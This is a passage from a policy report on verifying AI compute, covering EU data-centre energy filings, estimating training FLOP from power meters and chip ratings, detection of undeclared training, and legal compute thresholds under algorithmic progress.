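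*China's AI Chip Industry Takes Root* cites a November 2025 Reuters report that all new state-funded data centres in China had to use domestic chips. According to eWeek's *China Blocks Foreign AI Chips in State Data Centers*, most large data centres there have had some government funding, so the rule could cover the vast majority of current projects. One facility that had planned to use Nvidia chips was suspended.

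### What the filings could tell an overseer

An official with access to the EU filings could learn who runs a site, roughly where it is, how much computing equipment it can power and how much energy it used in a year. The March draft gives the location only as a statistical region, typically with 150,000 to 800,000 inhabitants, but the site's name and operator should usually be enough to find the building.

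The 500-kilowatt threshold is low enough for AI oversight. At the earlier estimate of about 10,000 H100s for a 10 MW facility, 500 kilowatts would support about 500 chips. That is a tenth of the number at each of the 5,000-chip sites that Scher and Thiergart warned could together carry out one large training run.

The official could also compare a site's computing energy with the most its equipment could have used. If the invented site has 12 MW of installed IT power and its computers average 10 MW, they use 83 per cent of their maximum power. Either a training cluster or a busy service answering users could run at that level.

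An annual energy figure does not show when the energy was used. A cluster that trained at 12 MW for three months and then idled at 3.6 MW for the rest of the year would have the same annual figure as one that ran at just under half its capacity all year. Reporting also lags, so a training run in January 2026 would first appear in a filing due in May 2027.

Power, energy and PUE figures don't show how much computation a site did. Two sites can report the same figures even if one has chips several times as efficient as the other's. Converting a site's energy use into FLOP requires knowing its chips, their precision and their utilisation.

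The site's total energy is probably the easiest figure to check, because the electricity supplier also records it. The split between computing and overheads is easier to falsify. If the invented site claimed a PUE of 1.5 instead of 1.2, its computers would appear to draw 8 MW instead of 10 MW, which would hide a fifth of their energy use. The operator's only penalty would be a D on the label instead of a B. The March draft relies on automatic database checks and member states to catch errors, and leaves auditing as a possibility for the later review.

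The filings also leave out some of the sites that a treaty inspector would most want to see. Under the draft, a data centre of any size does not have to file if it exclusively supports a member state's defence and civil protection.

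## Estimating computation from metered energy

Every operation a chip performs uses some energy, so an electricity meter sets a ceiling on how much computing a cluster can have done:

Computation (FLOP) ≤ energy (joules) × best efficiency (FLOP per joule)

The chips' top speed sets another ceiling:

Computation (FLOP) ≤ number of chips × peak speed (FLOP/s) × time (seconds)

The real total has to be below both the speed ceiling and the energy ceiling, so an inspector should use whichever is lower. The speed ceiling requires a chip count but no meter. If the chips ran at full power the whole time, the energy ceiling is at least as high as the speed ceiling, so the meter adds information only when the chips drew less than full power, for example because they sat idle for part of the period.

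### A worked case

Suppose 10,000 Nvidia H200s run for 90 days at their maximum rated power of 700 watts. Together they draw 7 MW and use 5.4 × 10^13 joules, or about 15 GWh. At its 16-bit peak, an H200 does 1.41 × 10^12 FLOP per joule, and at its 8-bit peak it does twice as many. The total then depends on what the inspector assumes about how the operator used the chips:

| Assumption | FLOP in 90 days |
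|---|---|
| 16-bit peak | 7.7 × 10^25 |
| 16-bit, 40 per cent utilisation | 3.1 × 10^25 |
| 8-bit peak | 1.5 × 10^26 |

All three totals exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. At 16 bits, the operator could have stayed below it only by keeping utilisation under 13 per cent, and the meter does not measure utilisation. The calculation is more useful for a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the level at which the revoked 2023 US order required companies to report training runs. This cluster could not have reached that level at 16 bits, although it could have at 8 bits.

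Low energy readings are more informative than high ones. H200s running at their peak 8-bit rate use about 3.5 × 10^12 joules, or 1 GWh, to perform 10^25 FLOP. If all the H200s at a site had together used less than half that energy, an inspector could safely rule out a run of 10^25 FLOP, even allowing for power limits that make the chips more efficient.

### Moving the meter away from the chips

An inspector will rarely have a meter on each chip. The 10,000 H200s would fill 1,250 servers of eight, and at 10 kW per server the cluster would draw 12.5 MW. If the site had a PUE of 1.62, close to the European average, the meter at its edge would read about 20 MW. The table shows what happens if the inspector multiplies each reading by the chip's own 16-bit efficiency, without removing the energy that other equipment used:

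| Meter position | Power | Energy in 90 days | Calculated ceiling, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 7 MW | 5.4 × 10^13 J | 7.7 × 10^25 |
| Servers | 12.5 MW | 9.7 × 10^13 J | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| Whole site | 20 MW | 1.6 × 10^14 J | 2.2 × 10^26 |

The site reading gives a ceiling almost three times too high. The inspector can subtract the overheads, but as Baker and colleagues point out, this requires estimating the energy use of each extra piece of equipment behind the meter.

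These estimates can be quite inaccurate. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) reports that servers with eight H100s and a maximum rating of 10.2 kW averaged 7.7 to 7.8 kW in the most demanding language-model training, and drew 8.4 kW in a stress test and 1.8 kW when idle. If H200 servers behave similarly, the 12.5 MW in the example is close to a maximum rating, and a real training run would draw closer to 9.7 MW.

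An inspector who used the ratings to divide up the metered power could underestimate the computation, to the operator's advantage. By the ratings, the accelerators receive 56 per cent of the servers' power (7 MW out of 12.5 MW). Applying that share to a reading of 9.7 MW would give the accelerators about 5.4 MW, and the ceiling on 16-bit computation would be 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP. But if the fans, processors and other parts were drawing much less than their ratings, the accelerators could have been getting the full 7 MW, and the calculated ceiling would be 22 per cent too low. To get a safe ceiling, an inspector has to assume that everything except the accelerators drew as little as it plausibly could.

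The same applies to PUE. If the site's real PUE were 1.2 instead of 1.62, nearly 17 MW of a 20 MW reading would reach the servers. If 72 per cent of that went to the accelerators, the 16-bit ceiling would be 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, 74 per cent above the original figure. A reliable count of 10,000 chips would bring the ceiling back down to 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP, but that limit would be calculated from the chip count without using the meter reading.

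### Compute accounting with power sensors

Compute accounting supplements evidence from the hardware and the meter with the operator's own account of what it ran. In the version that Baker and colleagues describe, the operator declares its models, data and code. Inspectors work out how many operations the declared work needed, either by analysing the code or by rerunning parts of it on computers they trust. Rerunning also helps to show that the work took place. The inspectors then compare the declared work with the total use they estimate from sensors. If the declared work explains nearly all of the total, those chips could not also have carried out a large secret run.

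The simplest way to estimate the total is to count chip-hours, the unit in which cloud companies bill their customers. Electricity meters on each server's supply show when its chips are active. The inspectors assume that the operator ran the declared work efficiently and calculate how long it should have taken:

Chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

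The cluster in the example provides 21.6 million chip-hours over 90 days. Suppose the operator declares a 16-bit training run of 3 × 10^25 operations, and the inspectors assume 50 per cent utilisation, which Baker and colleagues say is already common in training. The run should have taken 16.8 million chip-hours, which leaves 4.8 million unexplained, enough for another 8.5 × 10^24 operations. But an operator that achieved only 39 per cent utilisation would have needed every chip-hour for the declared run. Inspectors therefore cannot tell from this estimate whether an operator is honest but has mediocre software, or is efficient and hiding computation. Baker and colleagues suggest assuming a utilisation that operators can reach in practice, and giving honest operators technical help to reach it.

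Inspectors could instead estimate the operations directly from power, by multiplying the power at each moment by the chips' efficiency at that moment and adding up the results:

Total operations = ∫ P(t) × E(t) dt

Multiplying power in watts by efficiency in FLOP per joule gives an estimate of computation in FLOP per second. A certified rating could supply the efficiency values, but efficiency changes with the type of work, clock speed, temperature and hardware wear. Baker and colleagues expect that inspectors might get only a list of possible computation totals, such as one for training and another for answering users. The operator would then have to produce the results of one of the listed types of work.

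A power-based total also includes repeated work, because operators often discard intermediate results during training to save memory and recalculate them later. Hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU) counts these repeated operations, while model FLOP utilisation (MFU) excludes them. In each training step, the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the model, takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, which produces the model's output. Repeating the whole forward pass therefore adds about a third to the total, so a run declared at 3 × 10^25 FLOP would use about 4 × 10^25. Inspectors could limit the ratio of HFU to MFU or ban recalculation, but a ban would make training substantially less efficient.

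A third approach compares the pattern of power use over time with the pattern that the declared work should produce. It needs finer measurements, which also reduce the error in the other two approaches. A few ordinary meters can cover a whole site, but measuring each chip might require a device between every chip and its power supply. Baker and colleagues suggest one sensor per rack for inspectors who can accept a larger error. Inspectors would also have to look for hidden cables and unmetered generators.

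Baker and colleagues list several unsolved problems besides modelling utilisation and power. Inspectors need tests to detect code and data designed to fool a partial rerun, suitable sensors, and tamper-proof server enclosures. Even at its best, they write, monitoring from outside the chip suits agreements that can tolerate a fairly large error. That probably means the early years of an agreement, because better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given capability, so a small undeclared share matters more over time.

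### The error budget

The most systematic measurements of these errors come from Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, who tested Nvidia's A100, the generation before the H200. They ran a large matrix multiplication in 60 variations, changing the number format, the data values and where the data sat in memory. The table shows how much the energy per operation varied with each factor while the others stayed the same:

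| Factor | Most expensive ÷ cheapest | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Number format, 32-bit to 8-bit | 13.5 | measured |
| Data values | 1.88 | measured |
| Location of data in memory | 1.04 | measured |
| Clock speed and voltage | about 1.5 | estimated |

Number format has by far the largest effect, but the figure of 13.5 overstates the problem for AI, because AI does little of its heavy arithmetic at 32 bits. Going from 16 bits to 8 reduced the energy per operation by only about 30 per cent, although the datasheet lists twice the speed at 8 bits, which would suggest a reduction of 50 per cent.

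The A100 also fell short of its advertised speed. It reached 247 trillion of the 312 trillion operations per second on its datasheet at 16 bits, and 308 trillion of 624 trillion at 8 bits. If the H200 fell short by the same proportions, the two ceilings in the worked case would drop to 6.1 × 10^25 and 7.6 × 10^25 FLOP. An inspector shouldn't lower them on this evidence, though, because another team might write faster code for the same chip.

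A chip's power use depends partly on the data it processes, because transistors use energy when they switch, and multiplying zeros or repeated numbers causes less switching. Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022) found in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* that an A100's power could vary by up to 67 per cent for the same 64-bit matrix multiplication, depending only on the numbers in the matrices. According to *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), the chip was also about 4 per cent slower with random numbers than with a fixed value, so its efficiency differed by a factor of about 1.7. The same paper describes a 2024 study by Gregersen and others that found power changes of nearly 40 per cent on an A100 and repeated some tests on an H100 and two other chips.

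A laboratory that tested chips on zeros would measure an efficiency that no useful training run could match. Kimpson and colleagues measured a minimum of 0.51 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for each extra 8-bit operation on zeros. When they ran a layer of a real language model, mostly at 8 bits, the minimum was 2.53 picojoules, about five times as much. A ceiling on computation based on zeros is safe, but much of the computation it allows for would be useless.

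Memory location has a small effect only when the work reuses each number many times, as this test did. Generating text for one user reuses numbers very little, so the effect would be much larger.

Utilisation has no effect on the ceiling, but it determines how far below the ceiling the real total lies. Baker and colleagues give a range from under 1 per cent to around 90 per cent across AI workloads. Power is a poor guide to where in that range a cluster falls. Newkirk and colleagues built a formula that predicts a server's energy use from the operations in each training step, with an average error of 11.4 per cent, compared with 27 to 37 per cent for estimates based on rated power. That is a good result for planning a power supply, but an inspector needs to go the other way, from energy to operations, and there the formula is of little help. In their data, two language-model runs drew an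 average of 7.67 and 7.79 kW per server even though one did 64 times as many operations per server in each step. (Larger steps take longer, so this was not a 64-fold difference in speed.)

*Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026) reports measurements of 64-bit matrix multiplication on the H100 and H200 at power limits from 200 to 700 watts. Above 500 watts, each step up in the limit made the chips only about 10 per cent faster. If each step was 100 watts, the chips were about 16 per cent more efficient at 500 watts than at 700. At the same limit, the H100 was slightly faster than the H200 because the H200's memory takes more of the available power. An inspector could not tell from total processing performance that the two chips need separate efficiency ratings, because it is the same for both.

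### How much work a meter could miss

Kimpson and colleagues use these measurements to calculate how much undeclared work a power meter could miss. They express this work as a share of the chip's capacity, which is the most operations the chip could do in the declared number format over the period.

Two limits apply. The energy for the undeclared work has to fit within the inspector's uncertainty about the energy for the declared work and the chip's background power. The undeclared work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. If the declared work uses a share *h* of the chip's capacity, the limits are:

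Energy limit = [h × (r_high − r_low) + b] ÷ r_hidden

Time limit = (1 − h) × speed ratio

Here r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest energy that a declared operation might use, and r_hidden is the lowest energy for an undeclared one. The term *b* is the uncertainty in background power divided by the chip's peak speed. The speed ratio compares the peak speed of the undeclared number format with that of the declared one.

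For declared work at 16 bits and undeclared work at 8 bits on an A100, r_high is 2.19 picojoules, r_low is 1.10, r_hidden is 0.51, *b* is 0.13 and the speed ratio is 2. The worst case for the inspector is at h = 0.42, where both limits are 1.16. This means that more work could go undetected than the chip could do in the entire period at 16 bits. Without a meter, the time limit alone would allow up to 2, so the meter reduces the maximum undetected work by less than half.

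This result assumes that inspectors have confirmed that the declared work ran and in which number format. It is pessimistic because it sets every uncertain quantity to the value that most helps a cheat, and there may be no real schedule that achieves all of these values at once. In tests on an A100, the largest amount that passed the energy check was 0.41.

More information reduces the limit considerably. In this table, each row adds to what the inspectors know in the row above. The last column applies the A100 shares to the 10,000 H200s, which is only a rough guide:

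| What the inspectors know | Undeclared work, share of capacity | Worked case, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Number format of the declared work | 1.16 | 8.9 × 10^25 |
| Clock speed, and the energy the declared work uses when rerun | 0.34 | 2.6 × 10^25 |
| That undeclared work would resemble the language-model layers tested | 0.071 | 5.5 × 10^24 |
| That the chip was loaded and running throughout | 0.059 | 4.5 × 10^24 |

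The second row depends on knowing the clock speed, and no method of reading it is yet ready for use on an operator the inspectors don't trust. Without the clock speed, rerunning the declared work leaves the limit at about 1. The third row relies on an assumption about what a cheat would want to do, which no meter can confirm.

Even in the last row, computation equal to almost half of the EU's threshold could go undetected. Governments have the most reason to want meters at the largest sites, but meters are least useful there. The error is a share of capacity, so ten times as much computation could go undetected at a cluster ten times as large, while the threshold stays the same.

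Metering limits undeclared work much more tightly when the operator declares the chips idle. With h = 0, the energy limit is 0.26 of capacity, and it falls to about 0.05 if the undeclared work uses as much energy per operation as the language-model layers did. An agreement that required some clusters to stay switched off or idle would be much easier to check by meter than one that limited how much computation a busy cluster could do.

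All these figures come from single chips, and Kimpson and colleagues read the energy from the chips' own sensors. Using an outside meter would add errors from the meter, the power supply and the cooling. They do not extend the calculation to a whole facility, where an operator could also choose how to spread the declared work among the chips.

### Telling training from other work

An energy total also includes the energy the chips used for any non-AI work. Baker and colleagues suggest that an operator could move such work to other kinds of chips, or let inspectors examine the code if it isn't sensitive. Inspectors could also try to recognise training from how power use changes over time.

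In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used simulated readings from a site meter to test whether power use can reveal training runs. In large runs, the chips alternate between calculating, which uses a lot of power, and exchanging results, which uses less, in a cycle of about a second. A meter that takes at least two readings a second can pick up this cycle, and their method follows it as it gradually speeds up or slows down. With five minutes of readings, the method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs that the operator made no effort to hide, with false alarms in 1 per cent of cases. Checking a site every five minutes would therefore produce about three false alarms a day.

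In simulations of operators trying to disguise their training, the most effective disguise still left at least 87 per cent of runs detectable over a full day. In small-scale experiments, it also increased the computation needed to reach the same result by 93 to 267 per cent. These results are encouraging, but the researchers chose many of the settings for the simulated inference traffic, and nobody has yet tried the detection method on a real multi-chip site. The method also flags other work with a cycle similar to that of training.

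A sensor on an individual chip can pick up much finer patterns. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current probe to the supply cable of one H200 NVL, the plug-in card version of the H200. He recorded the chip while it was idle and while it served a small language model, then set an alarm for any pattern that did not match those recordings. The system flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained training. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among the declared work, typically within three seconds.

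It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, which is a good result for a single chip. At the same rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. This is a real problem for large clusters, although one alarm is too few to establish the rate, and a cluster-wide system could combine readings from many chips.

The method also depends on an honest recording of the declared work. If the recording leaves out some permitted activity, the alarm goes off constantly and the inspectors notice. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the system can treat training as normal and raise no alarm. Kimpson recommends testing the system with known training work, although this does not expose every kind of corrupted recording. Scher and Thiergart think it is difficult to classify a well-resourced state's work from power readings, but that it could be feasible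 if inspectors had temporary access to the state's code.

### What an efficiency certificate would need

A certificate for this purpose should give the best efficiency a chip can reach in each number format, as a curve over a range of power limits. A single typical value would be unsafe because an operator with better than typical efficiency could exceed the inspector's ceiling on computation.

An efficiency measured at full power makes the ceiling on computation too low for chips running at lower power, as in the earlier example of the invented accelerator. If the chips in the worked case had averaged 3.5 MW instead of 7 MW, and the H200 behaved like the invented accelerator, the inspector's 16-bit ceiling would be too low by 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the EU's threshold.

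Chips that run at half power throughout and chips that run at full power half the time can give the same average reading, so the inspector should assume whichever pattern allows the most computing. If the average is above the chip's most efficient power setting, that pattern is running steadily at the average power. If the average is below that setting, the pattern is running the chips at their most efficient setting for part of the time and switching them off for the rest.

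The laboratory should measure the curve twice, once with zeros, which use the least energy, and once with data values from a real AI model. The zeros would give a ceiling on computation that holds for any work, and the realistic values would give a lower ceiling for work that resembles AI training. The laboratory should also test several chips and certify the most efficient, since an operator could select the best ones. Kimpson and colleagues found that A100s of the same model agreed to within 2 to 3 per cent, so the allowance for variation between chips could be small.

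When meters are not on the chips, the certificate also needs to state the lowest power the rest of the server can draw while the accelerators are busy. It should also give the range of idle power, because uncertainty about background power accounts for about 70 per cent of the undeclared work in the last row of the table above.

The certificate should state the firmware and driver versions used in the test, because an update that allowed lower voltages could make the chip more efficient than its certified best. The laboratory would then have to measure the curve again.

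## What hardware performance says about AI capability

An inspector with a certified chip rating, a chip count and a meter could at best work out how many operations a cluster had performed. Lawmakers mostly care about what the resulting model can do, but they use the number of operations as a stand-in, partly because nobody can test a model before it exists.

### From chips to training compute

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) estimate the computation used to train a model by multiplying the maximum possible computation (number of chips × peak speed × time) by utilisation.

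A chip rating gives only the peak speed, and training uses only part of it. Meta, for example, trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, using about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. At 40 per cent utilisation, that would take 68 days. Utilisation in language-model training is typically between 20 and 60 per cent, so someone who knew only the type and number of chips and the length of the run could put the total anywhere from 1.9 × 10^25 to 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

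A second method uses the model instead of the hardware:

Training compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

For each token, the forward pass takes about two operations per parameter and the backward pass about four. The two methods of estimating training compute give similar answers when developers publish enough detail. Erben and colleagues found that the estimates for 23 models differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, which matters little for thresholds a factor of ten apart. They recommend that developers report both figures, so that a false claim about one would have to match the other.

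Faster chips are only one reason the compute used to train notable AI models grew four- to fivefold a year from 2018 to 2024. Training runs also became longer and clusters larger. The number of chips, which a per-chip rating does not measure, has recently become the main factor.

Numerical precision further weakens the connection between hardware performance and AI capability. An H200 performs twice as many operations per second at 8 bits as at 16, but its total processing performance is the same at both, because that rating multiplies operations per second by bit length. Training thresholds count operations regardless of bit length. Erben and colleagues report that, for the same number of operations, a model trained at 32 bits is only marginally better than one trained at 16. If the same held between 16 and 8 bits, an operator who switched to 8 could train a similar model in half the time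 without any change in the chips' rating.

### Why training compute became the usual proxy

Developers judge a language model's general quality by its loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token in unfamiliar text. Loss falls fairly smoothly as training compute rises, a pattern known as a scaling law. Erben and colleagues illustrate this pattern with 231 language models.

Training compute also has practical advantages for a regulator. A developer can estimate it while planning a run, and a cloud company can help check it without seeing the model. Runs that use more compute also cost more, so rules based on compute apply mainly to companies with a lot of money.

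Compute roughly predicts a model's average performance over many tasks, but it is a poor predictor of performance on any single task. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, models once needed about 34 billion parameters to score 80 per cent. Researchers later used specially generated training data to raise a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score from 45 to 68 per cent, with about 2 per cent more compute. Small models still seem to lack the broader reasoning of large ones, so doing well on one test does not make them equivalent.

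Changes that take little compute can improve large models too. The Allen Institute for AI trained its Tülu 405B model to prefer the better of two answers, which raised its average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. Erben and colleagues estimate that this step took about 1/80,000 of the compute already used on the model.

### Training thresholds in law

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a useful threshold as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what officials can measure. These are the main training-compute thresholds in EU and US rules:

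| Rule | Threshold, FLOP | Consequence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act guidelines | 10^23 | Model presumed to be general-purpose | In use since 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Model presumed to pose systemic risk | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Report to the federal government | Revoked January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Transparency and incident reporting | In force since January 2026 |

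The lower EU figure corresponds to models with about a billion parameters that can generate text, images or video, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the higher figure. They then have to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack.

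A model above the 10^25 threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its developer can argue that it doesn't, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold.

The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began in August 2026. A law passed in July postponed other parts of the AI Act but left the rules for general-purpose models on schedule, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains.

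France and Germany wanted to raise the threshold to spare local companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. The Commission can change it without reopening the law, but by April 2026 it had not committed to doing so, even though tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

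Officials also have to decide which computation counts. The Commission's guidelines count pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Erben and colleagues would leave out most synthetic data generation, because developers can reuse the data for other models and an auditor can hardly tell which model produced it. These are practical reasons, but leaving it out makes training compute a worse proxy for capability. A small model can learn a great deal from a large model's answers, and its own training compute is then a poor measure of the computation behind its abilities.

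### Better algorithms and a fixed threshold

Algorithmic progress reduces the computation needed to reach a given level of performance. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) discusses a 2024 estimate that algorithmic efficiency improved 22,000-fold in ten years, or about 2.7-fold a year, often rounded to 3. Hardware following Moore's law would have improved only 32-fold over the same period.

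Other recent estimates are nearer 6 times a year, with wide uncertainty. Estimates based on newer models matching the performance of older ones are higher still. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds that the compute needed to match earlier models fell by a factor of 2 to 400 a year, with a median of about 10, but warns that this method has little data and is quite unreliable. Catching up may be easier than leading, since followers can copy published methods and learn from a stronger model's output.

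This table applies each rate for three years to a model that originally took 10^25 FLOP to train. The chip counts assume H200s running at 16 bits and 40 per cent utilisation for 90 days. The original model would have needed about 3,250 chips.

| Efficiency gain per year | Gain over three years | FLOP for the same capability | H200s needed | Original compute equivalent to a new 10^25 FLOP run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
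| 3 times | 27 times | 3.7 × 10^23 | 120 | 2.7 × 10^26 |
| 6 times | 216 times | 4.6 × 10^22 | 15 | 2.2 × 10^27 |
| 10 times | 1,000 times | 10^22 | 3 | 10^28 |

EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, so this calculation covers roughly the time since then. If the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of 6 each year, a model as capable as one trained at the 10^25 threshold in 2023 would now need less than the EU's 10^23 figure for general-purpose models.

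The fastest observed rates of improvement cannot continue. At a 400-fold improvement per year, three years of progress would let one H200 repeat the original training run in under seven minutes.

Even the lowest rate in the table is an average of uneven progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72 per cent of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, to the replacement of LSTMs, which process text one step at a time, by Transformers, the design behind today's language models. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The gains also depend on scale. For a training run of 10^16 FLOP, which is tiny by current standards, they could be as little as 20-fold over ten years, or 1.35 times a year. The next three years could therefore bring much less than a 27-fold gain, or much more if someone finds another change as important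 as the Transformer.

Officials who want to keep covering the same capability would have to lower the threshold as algorithms improve. This would also bring in many older models that used a lot of compute but are no longer impressive. If officials only want to watch the most advanced models, they would need to raise the threshold, because the largest training runs grow four- to fivefold a year, or 64 to 125 times in three years.

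Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year, aiming to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Their forecasts of how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007, so a regulator could hardly plan its staffing around the current threshold.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Developers now use this method heavily to teach models to reason through problems. Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B took about 1 per cent as much compute as its pre-training. For DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, they estimate that training after pre-training took about 20 per cent of the total compute.

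This is a problem for a rule that covers a single training run, because the final model may come from several runs by different companies. Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model becomes its provider if it uses more than a third of the original training compute to do so, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. R1's 20 per cent equals a quarter of the compute spent before it, so a separate company that had done the same work on another developer's model would probably have stayed below that limit.

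Reinforcement learning also changes which chips are useful for training, because much of the work is generating attempts, as in ordinary use of a model. AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing system that learned from games against itself, is an extreme case. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move and 10^11 to learn from it, a ratio of 540 to 1.

The text-generation part of training favours chips with high memory bandwidth, so Nvidia's H20 could be quite good at it despite its low arithmetic speed. A rating based on peak arithmetic misses more of a chip's value as generation takes up a larger share of training.

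### Computation when the model is used

A trained model can often do better on a hard problem by writing out a longer chain of reasoning, or by making many attempts and keeping the best. This takes no extra training, and the laws that set training thresholds do not count the added computation. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training when a model answers directly might need only 10^24 when the model spends more computation on each answer, though these figures are illustrative, not measured. Repeated attempts help much more when someone can check the answers, as in programming or mathematics.

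The extra computation can be small enough for one chip. If a model with 70 billion parameters makes 100 attempts at a problem and writes 10,000 tokens each time, it uses about 1.4 × 10^17 FLOP. An H200 running at 5 per cent of its 8-bit peak would finish in about 24 minutes. Someone with a few difficult problems would not need a cluster, but a company that answered a million such questions a day would need about 16,000 chips. A limit on cluster size would therefore restrict the scale of use more than what the model can do for one determined user.

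*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes to include both kinds of computation in one measure, a weighted sum of the logarithms of training compute and inference compute:

Score = a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)

In a measure that gives training and inference compute equal weight, a hundredfold cut in training compute cancels out a hundredfold increase in inference compute. Such a measure describes the trade-off better than training compute alone, but it would be hard to put into law. Users choose how much compute to use on each question, so a developer has no single inference figure to report before release.

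### Training across separate sites

A rule about a single cluster assumes that the chips for a large training run have to be in one place. The traditional reason is that they exchange so much data. Llama 3.1 405B processed about 16 million tokens in each training step, which would take its 16,384 chips roughly six seconds at 40 per cent utilisation. After each step, the chips combine their gradients (the calculated corrections to the model's weights), and a full set takes up 810 gigabytes at 16 bits per value.

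If two sites each held half the chips and exchanged full gradients after every step, each would have to send about 135 gigabytes (1.1 terabits) per second. If they trained separately and combined their results only once every 100 steps, about 11 gigabits per second would be enough, but exchanging results less often usually makes training somewhat less efficient.

Reinforcement learning suits separate sites even better, because many sites can generate attempts and send back only the text and scores, provided they occasionally receive updated weights. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* similarly says that reinforcement learning needs fewer parameter updates between devices.

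Scher and Thiergart expect a state that secretly broke a treaty to favour highly distributed training, and recommend tracking chips rather than searching mainly for secret data centres. A limit on total training compute would still apply to a distributed run, but inspectors would have to know which sites were working together and add up the compute each one used. A company could also split its work among several cloud providers so that none of them saw the total.

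### More computation and wider access

More efficient chips let an operator with a fixed power supply do more computation. A 10 MW supply could run about 8,200 H200s in servers that draw 9.7 kW each. Over 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation, they would do about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP at 16 bits. Chips that did twice as many operations per joule would double that total for the same electricity bill. An agreement that limited power would then have to halve its limit to keep computation constant, and certified energy efficiency ratings would help in setting the new limit.

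Wider access to a given capability depends more on prices and algorithms. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour per chip, the 3,250 H200s in the earlier example would cost about $14 million for 90 days. If algorithms became 3 times as efficient each year, after three years a developer could reach the same capability with 120 chips for about $500,000, even if the chips and their ratings had not changed.

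Either effect can occur without the other. A chip that is twice as efficient but also twice as expensive mainly helps operators who are short of power. Lower prices for old chips can give many more people access to them without improving anyone's energy efficiency.

As access widens, the hardware becomes harder to detect. The 120 H200s would fit in 15 servers and draw about 145 kilowatts. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how data centres become less recognisable as they shrink. A site with 10,000 H100s usually has cooling equipment that looks too large for the building. At 1,000 chips, the cooling resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive on the outside.

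Leading developers also benefit from better algorithms. They have usually put the savings into larger models rather than spending less, so wider access to old capabilities does not necessarily let smaller developers reach the frontier. Erben and colleagues add that an old capability may become less dangerous as society adapts and defenders get better tools. This argument is reasonable for some risks, such as computer attacks that software updates can stop, but less reassuring where a defence would take decades to build.

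### How long large clusters remain a useful guide

Ansari calls the claim that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier", citing the combined effect of inference, tools built around models, and compression onto consumer hardware. He is right that compute alone does not determine capability, but a compute threshold only has to pick out most of the models that deserve a closer look, which officials can then test directly.

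Erben and colleagues write that this approach would fail completely if developers stopped training larger base models and kept improving old ones with post-training that uses little compute. Capability could then rise while total compute barely changed. In 2025 they saw no sign of this, and argued that extensive pre-training remained a foundation for the most capable models. A new capability that first appears in the largest models still needs very large clusters, so chip ratings and counts remain useful.

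The alternatives are also weak against a hostile state. Ansari rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or control how people use models. Fifteen build on technology already in commercial use, but he judged none of the twenty adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself.

How useful hardware ratings are in a treaty therefore depends heavily on the compute limit it sets. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, four would ban training runs above a set amount of compute. Two set the limit at 10^27 FLOP, one at 10^25 and one at 10^24. On the assumptions used above, a 90-day run would need about 325,000 H200s at the highest limit and 325 at the lowest. Inspectors have a good chance of finding the larger cluster, but the smaller one could be in an ordinary office building.

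Even the highest limit would contain a capability for only a few years. If algorithms became 3 times as efficient each year, it would take a little over three years for the number of chips needed to fall from 325,000 to about 10,000, roughly the size of the smallest site that satellites can detect reliably. It would take just under two years at 6 times a year, and about a year and a half at 10 times. Faster chips would shorten each period.

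## How ratings are tested and policed

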